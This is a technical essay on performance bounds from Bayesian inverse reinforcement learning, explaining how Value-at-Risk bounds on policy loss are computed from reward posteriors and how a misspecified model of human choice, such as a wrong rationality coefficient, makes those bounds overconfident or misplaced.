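# When performance bounds from inferred rewards can be trusted if the model of the human is wrong

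## How a reward posterior becomes a performance bound

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function, a numerical account of what someone wants, from how that person behaves. A programmer who cannot write down what counts as good driving can still drive, and a learning system can search for a reward that explains the driving and then optimise it. But a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained on an inferred reward may serve the person badly, and nobody has the true reward to check it against. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. Before anyone deploys the robot, they would want a high-confidence limit on how much worse its policy is than the best one. If that limit is too high, the robot can ask for more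 demonstrations.

Existing methods compute such bounds with little more than sampling and sorting. The difficulty is in their input, a probabilistic model of how people choose.

### Rewards, policies and policy loss

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward R(s) for being in state s, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π gives, for each state, a probability for each action. Its return is the discounted reward it collects on average:

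V(π; R) = E( R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … )

Most work on performance bounds writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) lists measurable facts about the state and w lists their weights. In Brown and Niekum's driving simulator, the reward depends on six yes-or-no features, five for which lane the car is in (two of the lanes are off the road) and one for whether it has hit another car. The return of a policy π is then w·μ(π), where μ(π) counts how often, with discounting, the policy makes each feature active. Once μ(π) is known, finding the policy's return under a thousand different rewards takes only a thousand short multiplications.

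Policy loss is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy under test, both measured under the same reward. A loss of zero means no policy does better under that reward.

### From behaviour to a distribution over rewards

Behaviour does not fully determine the reward behind it. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), a person shows a robot once how to put a vase in the centre of a table. The person may want the vase in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a cup. More demonstrations would rule out some of these, but *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. An algorithm that returns only its best guess at the reward does not show this uncertainty.

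In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping the whole range of candidates, each with a probability. Bayes' theorem combines a prior P(R), which says how plausible each reward was before anyone saw the data, with a likelihood P(D|R), the assumed probability of the demonstrations D if R were the true reward:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) · P(R)

The result, P(R|D), is the reward posterior. To write the likelihood one needs the optimal Q-value, Q(s, a; R), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally under R from then on. The standard likelihood is a product over all the state-action pairs in the data:

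P(D|R) = ∏ exp(β·Q(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β·Q(s, b; R))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b that the person could have taken in state s. The formula follows from Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people pick an option with probability proportional to exp(β times its value). The rationality coefficient β (Brown and Niekum write c) measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always choosing the best option. The probabilities of moving between states also affect the chance of seeing a given demonstration, but they are the same for every reward, so they cancel in the posterior.

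The value of β strongly affects what a learner infers from a mistake. Take a state with two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.1 under some reward. With β = 2 the person picks the better action 55% of the time, with β = 10 it is 73%, and with β = 100 it is better than 99.99%. If the person picks the worse action, then at β = 10 the probability of that reward falls by a factor of a little under two, compared with a reward that is indifferent between the actions. At β = 100 the factor is about 11,000. A learner that assumes β = 100 would therefore treat a single slip of the hand as nearly conclusive evidence about what the person values, while one that assumes β = 10 would give it little weight.

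The prior can be flat over some range or encode knowledge of the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a Gaussian or Laplace distribution when most states have negligible reward, and a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends for planning problems, where only a few goal states matter. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and leave the effect of other priors to future work.

Except in special cases, no formula gives the posterior directly, so the learner draws samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. The sampler starts from some weight vector and proposes a small step to a neighbouring one. It solves the decision problem for the new weights to get the Q-values, and from them the likelihood. If the new vector is more probable than the old one, the sampler moves there. If it is less probable, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stays where it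 is. Because the sampler uses only this ratio, the normalising constant in Bayes' theorem cancels. Over a long run, the chain visits each region of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. Solving a decision problem at every step takes a lot of computation. Ramachandran and Amir reduce this by starting each solution from the previous optimal policy, which usually changes little when the reward changes slightly. Brown and Niekum run 10,000 steps, discard the first 100 and keep every 20th, because neighbouring samples are nearly identical.

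Multiplying every weight by ten changes no optimal policy but multiplies the policy loss by ten, so without a fixed scale the loss could be any positive number. Brown and Niekum require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 (‖w‖₁ = 1), and their sampler takes only steps that preserve this. The condition excludes only the reward that is zero everywhere, because every other reward can be rescaled to satisfy it. Fixing the scale also gives β a definite meaning, since doubling the weights doubles every Q-value, which has exactly the same effect on the likelihood as doubling β. Later work sometimes sets the sum of squared weights to 1 instead, and neither the bounds nor the coefficients carry over from one convention to the other.

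### Sampling, sorting and reading off a bound

Return is linear in the reward, and Ramachandran and Amir use this to prove that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward also minimises the expected policy loss. The mean is therefore enough to choose a good policy. A performance bound also depends on the posterior's spread, because it concerns the bad cases.

The most cautious approach ignores the posterior and assumes the worst possible reward. With ‖w‖₁ = 1, the worst weight vector puts all its weight on the feature whose count differs most between the demonstrator and the policy under test, and the bound is that difference. The demonstrations may make this reward very improbable, and the bound is guaranteed only if the demonstrator is optimal and has given enough data to estimate the feature counts accurately. Brown and Niekum instead bound a quantile of the loss over the posterior,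 known in finance as the Value-at-Risk (VaR). The 0.95-VaR is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. Their algorithm takes the decision process without its reward, the policy to test, the demonstrations, β, the quantile level α and an error rate δ, and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw N reward functions from the posterior.
2. For each one, find the best achievable return and the return of the policy under test, and subtract the second from the first. This gives N policy losses.
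3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Compute k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1−α)) − ½⌉, where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1−δ, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Report the k-th smallest loss.

With N = 1000, α = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, z = 1.645, Nα = 950 and √(1000 × 0.95 × 0.05) = 6.89. The formula gives 950 + 11.34 − 0.5 = 960.84, which rounds up to 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest of the 1000 losses.

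The bound uses the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th because a thousand samples only approximate the posterior. The number of samples that fall below the true 95th percentile varies from run to run, with a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of about 7, so the 950th loss would fall below the true percentile about half the time. Using the 961st makes that unlikely. Brown and Niekum's index is one place too low, because the k-th loss reaches the percentile only if at most k−1 samples lie below it, and their binomial sum also includes the case of k samples. An exact binomial count gives 94.0% confidence for the 961st loss and 95.7% for the 962nd, and changing −½ to +½ in their formula gives 962. With this many samples, the error hardly matters. The count also assumes independent samples, so it helps to thin the chain.

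The two percentages in "a 95% confidence bound on the 95% Value-at-Risk" measure different things. The level α expresses uncertainty about the reward. After seeing the demonstrations, the learner gives 5% probability to rewards under which the loss exceeds the Value-at-Risk. The level 1−δ covers the error from drawing a finite number of samples, which shrinks towards zero with more computing time. With 100,000 samples, the formula picks the 95,113th smallest loss, and the safety margin falls from about one percentage point to a tenth of one. Neither percentage accounts for the possibility that the likelihood misdescribes the person. If β is ten times too high, the algorithm samples from the wrong distribution but still reports a 95% bound.

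Brown, Cui and Niekum remark that the sampling procedure can estimate the VaR over any distribution P(R|D). They mean this as an advantage, and it is one, because a better model of the person can be used without changing the procedure. But the procedure also produces a bound when the distribution is wrong. The same paper uses the bound to decide when the robot should stop asking for demonstrations. The robot keeps asking until the VaR of its policy loss is below a chosen threshold at every state it might start from, so if the bound is too low, it stops too early.

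### When a posterior quantile deserves the word "confidence"

Someone who relies on a 95% bound presumably wants it to be right 95% of the time. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, write the requirement down. For a policy under test, a method should return a lower bound such that

Pr( true performance ≥ bound ) ≥ 1 − δ

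where true performance means performance under the demonstrator's actual reward. This is a frequentist statement, one about how often a procedure succeeds over repeated data sets, and that frequency is the bound's coverage. Their solution is to take the δ-quantile of the policy's return over the reward posterior. (The symbol has changed its job here: δ now marks the quantile, which Brown and Niekum called α, and nothing corrects for the number of samples.) The requirement concerns the person's one true reward, and the answer is a statement about the learner's beliefs. Something has to connect them.

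Suppose that the true reward is drawn from the prior and the demonstrations D are drawn from the likelihood given that reward. The learner sees D, picks a policy and computes the α-quantile of that policy's loss over P(R|D). By Bayes' theorem, across all the cases that could produce this same D, the true reward follows the distribution P(R|D). So, by the definition of a quantile, the policy's loss under the true reward is at or below the α-quantile in at least a fraction α of those cases. The same holds for every other data set, and hence on average over all of them.

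*Approximate posterior recalibration* (Cai, Greengard and colleagues, 2026) states this property for ordinary parameter estimates, where Bayesian intervals have their nominal coverage by construction, with respect to the prior. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the checks based on this property to quantities that depend on both the data and the parameter. Policy loss needs this extension because the learner usually uses the data D to choose its policy.

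Simulations support this argument. Bajgar and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds (small maps in which an agent moves from square to square), drew a reward for each state from a Gaussian distribution, and simulated an expert with β = 2 who supplied five demonstrations of five steps. They then built 90% intervals for the reward of each state. Intervals from a careful Monte Carlo sampler contained the true reward 89% of the time, and those from their own faster approximation did so 90% of the time. For an older approximation, which they describe as overconfident, the figure was 52%. All three methods used the same demonstrations, so the shortfall came from the computation alone. These intervals are for rewards of single states rather than policy losses, but the same logic applies.

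Even in this favourable case, the guarantee is weaker than the frequentist requirement that the bound hold with probability 1−δ whatever the true reward is. The calibration argument shows only that it holds with that probability on average over rewards from the prior. Cai and colleagues illustrate the gap with a toy model in which an unknown quantity θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a single observation equals θ plus noise with standard deviation 1. The posterior is normal, centred on half the observation, and its 95th percentile lies 1.163 above that centre. The table shows how often θ stays below this percentile.

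| How θ and the observation really arise | The 95% bound holds |
|---|---|
| exactly as the model has it | 95% |
| θ is always 0 | 99% |
| θ is always 1 | 91% |
| θ is always 2 | 63% |
| θ is always 3 | 25% |
| θ comes from a normal distribution with mean 2 | 59% |
| the noise has standard deviation 2 | 85% |

The model is correct in the four rows with a fixed θ. A value of 3 is just very unusual under the prior, and the posterior pulls the estimate towards 0. The sixth row has a wrong prior. The last row has a wrong likelihood, which corresponds to setting β too high, since the learner treats the data as more precise than they are.

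Both of the bottom rows break the argument at the same step. If the demonstrations come from a process other than the one the learner assumes, the model is misspecified, and the rewards behind a given D follow that other process's posterior. The learner has computed a quantile of a different distribution, and no theorem relates the two, so coverage might be too low or too high.

Simulated checks cannot detect a wrong model of the human, because the model itself generates their data. Modrák and colleagues say that their method cannot reveal a discrepancy between the model's assumptions and the process that generated the real data, and they advise pairing it with checks against real observations. Cai and colleagues widen intervals that turn out too narrow in simulation, but their simulations also assume that the model is true. Widening the intervals would correct the overconfident approximation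 in the gridworlds, but it would not help a robot with the wrong idea of how people make mistakes.

### What the bound takes on trust

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the expert's reward comes from a known prior, that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, and that the expert's policy does not change over time. A VaR bound depends on all of these assumptions, and on several choices that are less visible in the formulas.

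- The value of β. Someone usually sets it before the data arrive. Brown and Niekum report that earlier researchers used anything from 25 to 500 for demonstrations from an expert policy, a twentyfold range for a number that sits in an exponent. They acknowledge that their method relies on an appropriate range for it, and leave tuning it to a particular demonstrator for later.
- The choice model. The likelihood contains optimal Q-values, which means that the person plans perfectly, knows how the world responds to each action, and goes wrong only at the moment of choosing. Mistakes become rarer the more they cost. Nothing in it represents a demonstrator who errs consistently in one direction, or who is still learning the task. It also treats each action as a separate piece of evidence. Brown and Niekum found the likelihood sensitive to state-action pairs that turn up much more often than others,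 and removed duplicates from the demonstrations before running the sampler, a sensible patch that the probability model itself does not call for.
- The features. Every reward in the hypothesis space, the set of rewards that can receive any probability at all, is a weighted sum of the features on the list. The features can be as complicated as the designer likes, so the linear form is no great restriction in itself. But if the person cares about something that is missing from the list, the posterior still spreads all of its probability over rewards that leave it out.
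- The prior. It determines what the bound averages over, and a reward to which it gives zero probability keeps zero probability however much evidence arrives.
- The choice set, meaning the options that the learner assumes the person was choosing among. It enters through the denominator of the likelihood. In the driving simulator the options are to move left, move right or stay in lane. Suppose that a real driver stays put because of a motorcycle that the learner's sensors missed. The learner still counts a move to the left as an option the driver turned down, and reads into it a preference for the present lane.

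## What a posterior does when its likelihood is wrong

When the assumed likelihood is wrong, the posterior still concentrates around some value as data accumulate. Statisticians have worked out in some detail which value that is and how wide the posterior is around it. A performance bound can be too narrow around the right value, which is an error of width, or centered on the wrong value, which is an error of location. Nearly all the general corrections that statistics offers are for errors of width.

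### Where the posterior settles

Each new choice the person makes multiplies the odds between two candidate rewards by the ratio of that choice's probabilities under the two rewards. The log odds therefore change by a sum of log ratios, which over many choices grows in proportion to their number. So the odds grow exponentially in favor of the reward with the higher average log-probability for the real data. The prior contributes only a fixed factor, which enough data overcome unless that reward's prior probability was zero.

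The usual way to measure this average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write p(x) for the frequency with which the person really makes choice x, and q(x) for the probability of x under a candidate reward and the assumed likelihood. Then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

with the sum running over all possible choices. It is zero if p and q agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Since p is the same for every candidate, the reward with the highest average log-probability is the one with the smallest divergence. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior of a wrong model concentrates, under fairly mild conditions, on the parameter values with the smallest divergence from the real process. In reward inference this is the pseudo-true reward. If the likelihood is right, the true reward has a divergence of zero and is itself a pseudo-true reward. If the likelihood is wrong, the posterior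 can close in on some other reward, and it does so just as firmly.

Berk's result allows for ties, which matter here because several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. The posterior then concentrates on the tied rewards, and the prior alone determines its distribution among them. The divergence averages over the situations in the data, so a reward that predicts a thousand uneventful lane changes well and one emergency stop badly has a small divergence, even if the policy's worst losses come from emergency stops.

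### How an interval gets too narrow

By the classical Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a correct model is approximately normal in large samples, and its variance equals the variance of its centre across data sets (*Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models*, 2022). This equality is why a 95% posterior interval contains the true value in about 95% of data sets.

Kleijn and van der Vaart extended the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to wrong models in 2012. The posterior is still approximately normal and concentrates around the best-fitting (pseudo-true) parameter value, but its variance no longer matches the sampling variance of the maximum-likelihood estimate. For a single parameter θ, the mismatch depends on two numbers, both evaluated at the pseudo-true value. Let ℓ(θ) be the log-likelihood of one observation.

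- A is the average curvature of the model's log-likelihood, that is, the average of −ℓ″(θ). It determines how sharply the posterior peaks.
- B is the variance of the slope ℓ′(θ), which statisticians call the score, over observations from the real process. It determines how much the best-fitting value jumps around between data sets.

After n observations, the posterior variance is 1/(nA). The best-fitting value is the one at which the slopes add up to zero, and a first-order expansion puts it at a distance of roughly (average slope)/A from the pseudo-true value. The average slope has variance B/n, so the best-fitting value has variance B/(nA²). The posterior's standard deviation is therefore √(A/B) times the real one, and a nominal 95% interval has coverage

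P( |Z| < 1.96 · √(A/B) )

where Z is a standard normal variable. In a correct model A equals B, and the formula returns 95%.

*Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (Wang, Pati and Bhattacharya, 2026) gives an example in which a Poisson model is fitted to counts from a geometric distribution with mean 1, such as the number of tails before the first head of a fair coin. The closest Poisson distribution also has mean 1, but its variance is 1, while the variance of the counts is 2. So A is 1, B is 2, and the 95% credible interval contains the true mean in 83% of data sets. More data do not improve the coverage, because the posterior variance and the sampling variance of the posterior mean shrink at the same rate.

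With several parameters, A and B become matrices. The posterior has covariance A⁻¹/n, but the estimate's actual sampling covariance is A⁻¹BA⁻¹/n, known as the "sandwich" covariance. According to *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023), the posterior's intervals can be overconfident or conservative, depending on the real distribution. Wu and Martin warn in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) that coverage may be arbitrarily far from the nominal level.

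Demonstrations can easily produce this kind of error. Suppose a robot records a person's actions ten times a second and one decision lasts a second, so each decision appears in the data as ten identical state-action pairs. The likelihood counts these as ten independent pieces of evidence. Per decision, the curvature goes up tenfold and the variance of the slope a hundredfold. A/B is then one tenth, and the 95% interval covers 46% of the time. Brown and Niekum delete duplicate pairs before sampling, which is a crude remedy for this problem.

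### A bound in the wrong place

Location errors can be much larger, even when there are only two options. A person repeatedly chooses between A and B. Option A is worth 0.5 more, in units that the learner knows, and the person's β is 2, so they pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2 × 0.5)), or 73% of the time. The learner assumes that β is 10, starts from a flat prior over the gap in value, and wants an upper bound on that gap, which is the loss from choosing B for the person.

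Under the learner's model, the person picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−10g)) if the gap is g. This matches the observed 73% when g = 0.1, so the posterior settles on that gap. At the true gap of 0.5, the model predicts that the person picks A 99.3% of the time, so each pick of B is strong evidence against that gap. The KL divergence there is 0.77, so each choice multiplies the odds against the true gap by about 2.2 on average. After 200 choices, the true gap is less probable than a gap of 0.1 by a factor of around 10⁶⁷.

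The width follows from the curvature, which for this model is β² × 0.73 × 0.27, or 19.7 per choice. After 200 choices, the posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√(200 × 19.7) = 0.016, and its 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the centre:

0.1 + 1.645 × 0.016 ≈ 0.13

The learner reports with 95% confidence that the loss from choosing B is at most 0.13, but the true loss is 0.5. When the posterior is calculated exactly, instead of by the normal approximation, the 95% bound reaches 0.5 in about 20% of data sets after ten choices and in fewer than 2% after twenty.

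The example is awkward because the learner's model fits the choices perfectly. At a gap of 0.1 the divergence is zero, A equals B, and the posterior's intervals have the right coverage for the gap of 0.1. The learner also predicts the person's next choice with exactly the right probability. Only the product of β and the gap enters the likelihood, so no number of choices between the two options can distinguish a careless person with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences. The learner needs other evidence to do that, such as choices between options whose values it already knows. If it errs in the other direction and assumes β = 1, it settles on a gap of 1.0 and reports a bound at least twice as high as it should be. The bound would then be safe, but a robot that waits for it to fall before acting might never act. The simulations in later sections examine how large these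 effects get in sequential tasks.

The fixed scale of Brown and Niekum's method, in which the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, stops the learner from shrinking all the values at once, but the error then shows up in their relative sizes. Suppose that the true weights on two features are 0.8 and 0.2 and that β is again 2. Half the person's choices offer a unit of the first feature against nothing, and the other half offer a unit of the second against nothing. The person takes the unit 83% of the time in the first kind of choice and 60% in the second. A learner that assumes β = 10 fits these frequencies best with weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. A policy that forgoes one unit of the second feature loses 0.2, but with enough data the learner's bound on that loss falls to 0.12.

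This misfit is at least detectable. The learner's model predicts that the person takes the first feature practically every time, but the person does so only 83% of the time. Anyone who compared the model's predictions with new choices would notice. Whether a wrong β is visible in the data therefore depends on whether the learner has some other parameter free to absorb the error.

### Counting the data for less

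The general repair for an overconfident posterior is to count the data for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η below 1:

P_η(R|D) ∝ P(D|R)^η · P(R)

Statisticians call η the learning rate. A generalised posterior also replaces the negative log-likelihood with another loss function, perhaps one less sensitive to outliers, but η plays the same part. With n observations, the posterior variance becomes 1/(nηA), so setting η = A/B makes it match the real variance of the estimate. For the robot that records every decision ten times, the right power is 0.1, which recovers exactly the posterior that counts each decision once.

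Raising the likelihood to a power between 0 and 1 helps the learner with the wrong β much less, because it flattens the likelihood without moving its peak. With a power of 0.1, the 200 choices count as 20, the posterior standard deviation rises from 0.016 to 0.050, and the bound rises from 0.13 to about 0.18. The table shows the 95% upper bound on the loss, by the normal approximation, when the person picks A exactly 73.1% of the time. The true loss is 0.50 throughout.

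| Choices observed | β = 2 (correct) | β = 10 | β = 10, power 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The bound from the correct model approaches 0.5 from above. The other two bounds approach 0.1, and the tempered posterior needs ten times as much data to get equally close. A low enough power would raise the bound to 0.5 for any given data set. With 200 choices, the exact calculation gives a power of about 0.013, which makes them count as much as two or three untempered choices. But the learner would have to know how wrong its β was to pick that power, and it might as well correct β instead.

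Lowering β in the Boltzmann likelihood is different from tempering the likelihood, even though β is called an inverse temperature. Lowering β from 10 to 2 changes the probability of picking A at a gap g from 1/(1 + exp(−10g)) to 1/(1 + exp(−2g)), which moves the peak of the likelihood from 0.1 to 0.5. Tempering keeps β fixed and raises the whole likelihood to a power, so the peak does not move. If a designer suspects that the demonstrator is noisier than the model assumes, lowering β is the appropriate correction.

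### How calibration chooses the learning rate, and for which target

A/B isn't known in advance, so most recent work estimates a good η from the data. Some methods match estimates of the two variances. Others aim for coverage, and the best known of these is from Syring and Martin (2019). It resamples the data set with replacement many times, computes a 95% interval from each resampled set, and measures how often the interval contains the estimate from the original data. It then repeats this for a range of learning rates and keeps the one for which that frequency is closest to 95%. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) reports that Wu and Martin found this approach often gave better coverage under misspecification than matching the variances did.

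This procedure is slow because every resampled data set and every candidate learning rate needs its own Monte Carlo run. Sugasawa instead draws one set of posterior samples and reweights them to imitate both the resampling and the change of rate, starting a new run only when the weights become too uneven. On heart disease data from 462 people, with 500 resamples, the original procedure took about three hours and Sugasawa's took 12 seconds, and both chose a learning rate of 0.25. In simulated regressions, his 95% intervals contained the true coefficients between 95% and 97% of the time.

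One of Sugasawa's simulations resembles the problem of learning from several demonstrators of uneven reliability. It has 20 groups of 15 observations each, and some groups contain far more outliers than others. With a fixed learning rate of 4, the 95% intervals contained the true value 81% of the time overall and 72% of the time in the quarter of groups with the most outliers. With a separate calibrated rate for each group, which the method pulls towards a common value for stability, the figures were 96% and 94%. The method succeeds here because the outliers scatter evenly around the true line, so they make the data noisier without shifting the best-fitting coefficients. The simulation is therefore a fair parallel for a demonstrator whose mistakes cancel out in the same way, but not for one who errs consistently in one direction.

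Sugasawa says that when the model is wrong, the calibrated interval should contain the parameter that minimises the average loss over the real process. For a likelihood, this is the pseudo-true parameter. He also says that his argument for the method is heuristic and gives no formal guarantee at the rate the method selects. The method aims for average coverage over the separate parameters, which he says does not ensure coverage for each one or for all of them together. A policy loss usually depends on several reward weights at once, so the lack of guaranteed joint coverage matters for performance bounds even when the intervals are centred on the right values.

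The resampling procedure would barely change the posterior for the person choosing between A and B. The original 200 choices give an estimated gap of about 0.1, and untempered intervals from resampled choices contain 0.1 about 95% of the time. By the procedure's criterion, the posterior is already well calibrated, so the procedure sets the learning rate to about 1 and the bound stays at 0.13.

Some newer methods do without a learning rate. Wang and colleagues replace the model's likelihood with one built from weights on the observations. For each candidate parameter value, they look for the most nearly equal weights under which that value satisfies the conditions for a best fit, and they use the product of those weights as the likelihood. A value that needs very uneven weights therefore gets a low likelihood. They prove that the resulting posterior has the sandwich covariance, so its intervals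 have the right coverage in large samples whether or not the model is right. Their criterion of fit uses only ratios of probabilities between neighbouring outcomes, so the method never has to compute the model's normalising constant. That could be useful for a Boltzmann model whose options are whole trajectories, because its normalising constant is a sum over an enormous number of them. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), by the same three statisticians, extends the idea to continuous data and to data that combine continuous measurements with locations on a map.

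Both papers guarantee coverage of a pseudo-true parameter, the value that brings the model closest to the true distribution. When the model is wrong, that value can depend on how closeness is measured. For the geometric counts, the closest Poisson distribution has mean 1 under KL divergence and mean 1.5 under the criterion that Wang and colleagues use, which compares the ratios between the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes. With a thousand observations, a calibrated 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 1.09 for the first target and from about 1.30 to 1.70 for the second. The two intervals do not overlap, although each method covers its own target 95% of the time. Calibration therefore does not determine which target the user needs.

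Their second experiment is closer to reward inference because the model omits a real feature of the data. The data are grids of 100 cells, each in one of three states. Neighbouring cells tend to match, and cells also tend towards the first state. The model includes the matching but omits the tendency towards the first state, much as a list of reward features might omit something the person cares about. With 150 grids and a tempered posterior built on their criterion, a calibrated learning rate gave 94.8% coverage, a quarter of that rate gave 99.8%, and four times the rate gave 67.8%. Getting the rate wrong clearly distorts coverage. But all three figures measure coverage of the pseudo-true matching strength, the value that best makes up for the omission, not of the matching strength that generated the grids.

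Other recent proposals have the same limit or a related one. *Variational bagging* (2025) addresses the mismatch between the posterior's covariance and the sandwich covariance by averaging posteriors from many resampled data sets, but resampling the same 200 choices still gives a centre of 0.1. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (Liu, Williams and Hannig, 2025) adjusts posterior regions so that they have frequentist coverage whatever prior the analyst chose. This would help with the rows in the earlier table where the true value was unusual under the prior, but the guarantee holds only "provided the data model is correctly specified."

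Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, go further and deny that a posterior quantifies uncertainty by itself. In their view it is a weighted collection of models, and an analyst has to justify any claim about coverage by testing predictions against new data. They also mention a result that complicates the case for tempering, from Wenzel and colleagues (2020), whose Bayesian neural networks predicted better when the data got more weight than Bayes' rule gives them, which corresponds to a power above 1. Melev and Kauermann are right to insist on outside checks, and a reward learner should compare its predictions with held-out choices. However, these tests check only choices, while the bound concerns a loss in value, which nobody observes. In the example with one gap, the learner with β = 10 would pass every such test.

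### Small errors in the model

The wrong β in the example is a large error, since at the true gap the assumed model gives the choice a probability of 99% and the real one gives it 73%. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015), Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan proved that even an arbitrarily small change to the model and prior can produce almost any posterior conclusion when the data are continuous and the modeller has only finite information about the distribution. They measured the size of the change in two ways, by agreement on a finite list of averages and by total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event.

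A small change to a model can completely change its posterior. Suppose a measurement x is normal with unknown mean θ and standard deviation 1, and the instrument reads 0.731402. For every θ outside a narrow band around 3, an altered model removes all the probability from an interval of width one millionth around that reading and spreads it over the other values. No event's probability changes by more than about four in ten million, so the two models are practically the same. But under the altered model only a θ in that band could have produced the reading, so the posterior puts all its probability there. A reading this precise is extremely improbable under every θ, so moving a tiny amount of probability is enough to change which θ the reading favors.

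The altered model is contrived, because its gap sits exactly where the reading fell and no modeller would put it there before seeing the data. But the theorem covers every model that the modeller's information leaves open, and that information does not exclude this one. A better objection is that total variation, the measure of closeness used here, lets a density drop to zero on a small interval, whereas a bound on the ratio of the two models' probabilities does not. If the assumed probability of every outcome is within 1% of the real one, a single observation can distort the posterior odds between two rewards by at most about 2%. These distortions multiply, however, and over 200 choices they could in the worst case reach a factor of more than fifty.

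Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan also report that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, as when a person chooses from a short menu. A demonstration that a robot records as joint angles to six decimal places is closer to the continuous case, so the brittleness result is a reason to distrust a likelihood that treats every recorded decimal as exact.

In *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening* (2019), Miller and Dunson condition on the event that the model produced data close to the observed data, rather than exactly those data. If closeness is measured by KL divergence and the tolerance follows an exponential distribution, the result is approximately a tempered posterior, with the likelihood raised to the power α/(α + n). Here n is the number of observations and α expresses how much the analyst trusts the model. The data therefore never count for more than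 α observations, however large n becomes.

In the two-option example, this changes only the bound on the loss from choosing B. With α = 20, the bound levels off at about 0.18 however many choices the learner sees, whereas with a fixed power of 0.1 it falls towards 0.1. The posterior is centred at 0.1 in both cases.

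## Theorems on which errors in the human model are harmless

The harm from a wrong likelihood depends on how the pseudo-true reward differs from the true one. In the two-option example, the learner with the wrong β inferred that A was better by 0.1 instead of 0.5. That error ruined its bound, but it still ranked A first.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify which errors in the assumed model of the human leave conclusions drawn from the inferred reward intact. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how much the inferred reward can change when the model is slightly wrong. Their results are mostly encouraging, while Skalse and Abate's are mostly discouraging. The theorems are compatible but rest on different assumptions, so anyone relying on a performance bound needs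 to know which assumptions hold.

### When two rewards count as equivalent

Skalse and Abate treat a model of the human as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The learner assumes the function is f, but the person behaves according to g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the person's policy exactly and infers a reward R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R*), where R* is the true reward. They also require that f can produce every policy that g produces, so the learner always finds a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly, and checking its predictions against new choices in the same setting would never reveal that f is wrong.

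The theorems use two standards for whether the inferred reward R_H is good enough. The looser one requires R_H and the true reward R* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order by expected return. The assumed human model f is robust to the actual human behavior g if every reward that the learner might infer is equivalent to R* by the chosen standard.

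Skalse and Abate consider rewards that may depend on the state, the action and the next state. They prove that two such rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of three operations turns one into the other.

- Scaling multiplies the whole reward by a positive constant.
- Potential shaping picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The agent collects a payment when it enters a state and hands it back when it leaves, so the payments cancel along every path except for a fixed amount that depends on the starting state.
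- Redistribution moves reward between the possible next states of an action in a way that leaves the action's average reward unchanged.

One of their lemmas describes every harmless error. If f would recover an equivalent reward from a person it describes correctly, then f is robust to g if and only if a person described by g behaves as f predicts for some reward equivalent to their own.

### What the three standard models tolerate

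The simplest model assumes that the person takes only optimal actions. The learner looks at which actions the person takes in each state and finds a reward that makes exactly those actions optimal. Under this model, rewards with the same optimal policies all predict the same behaviour, so by the lemma no error is harmless. The learner cannot recover the order of all policies even if the model is right, because many different orders share the same best policies.

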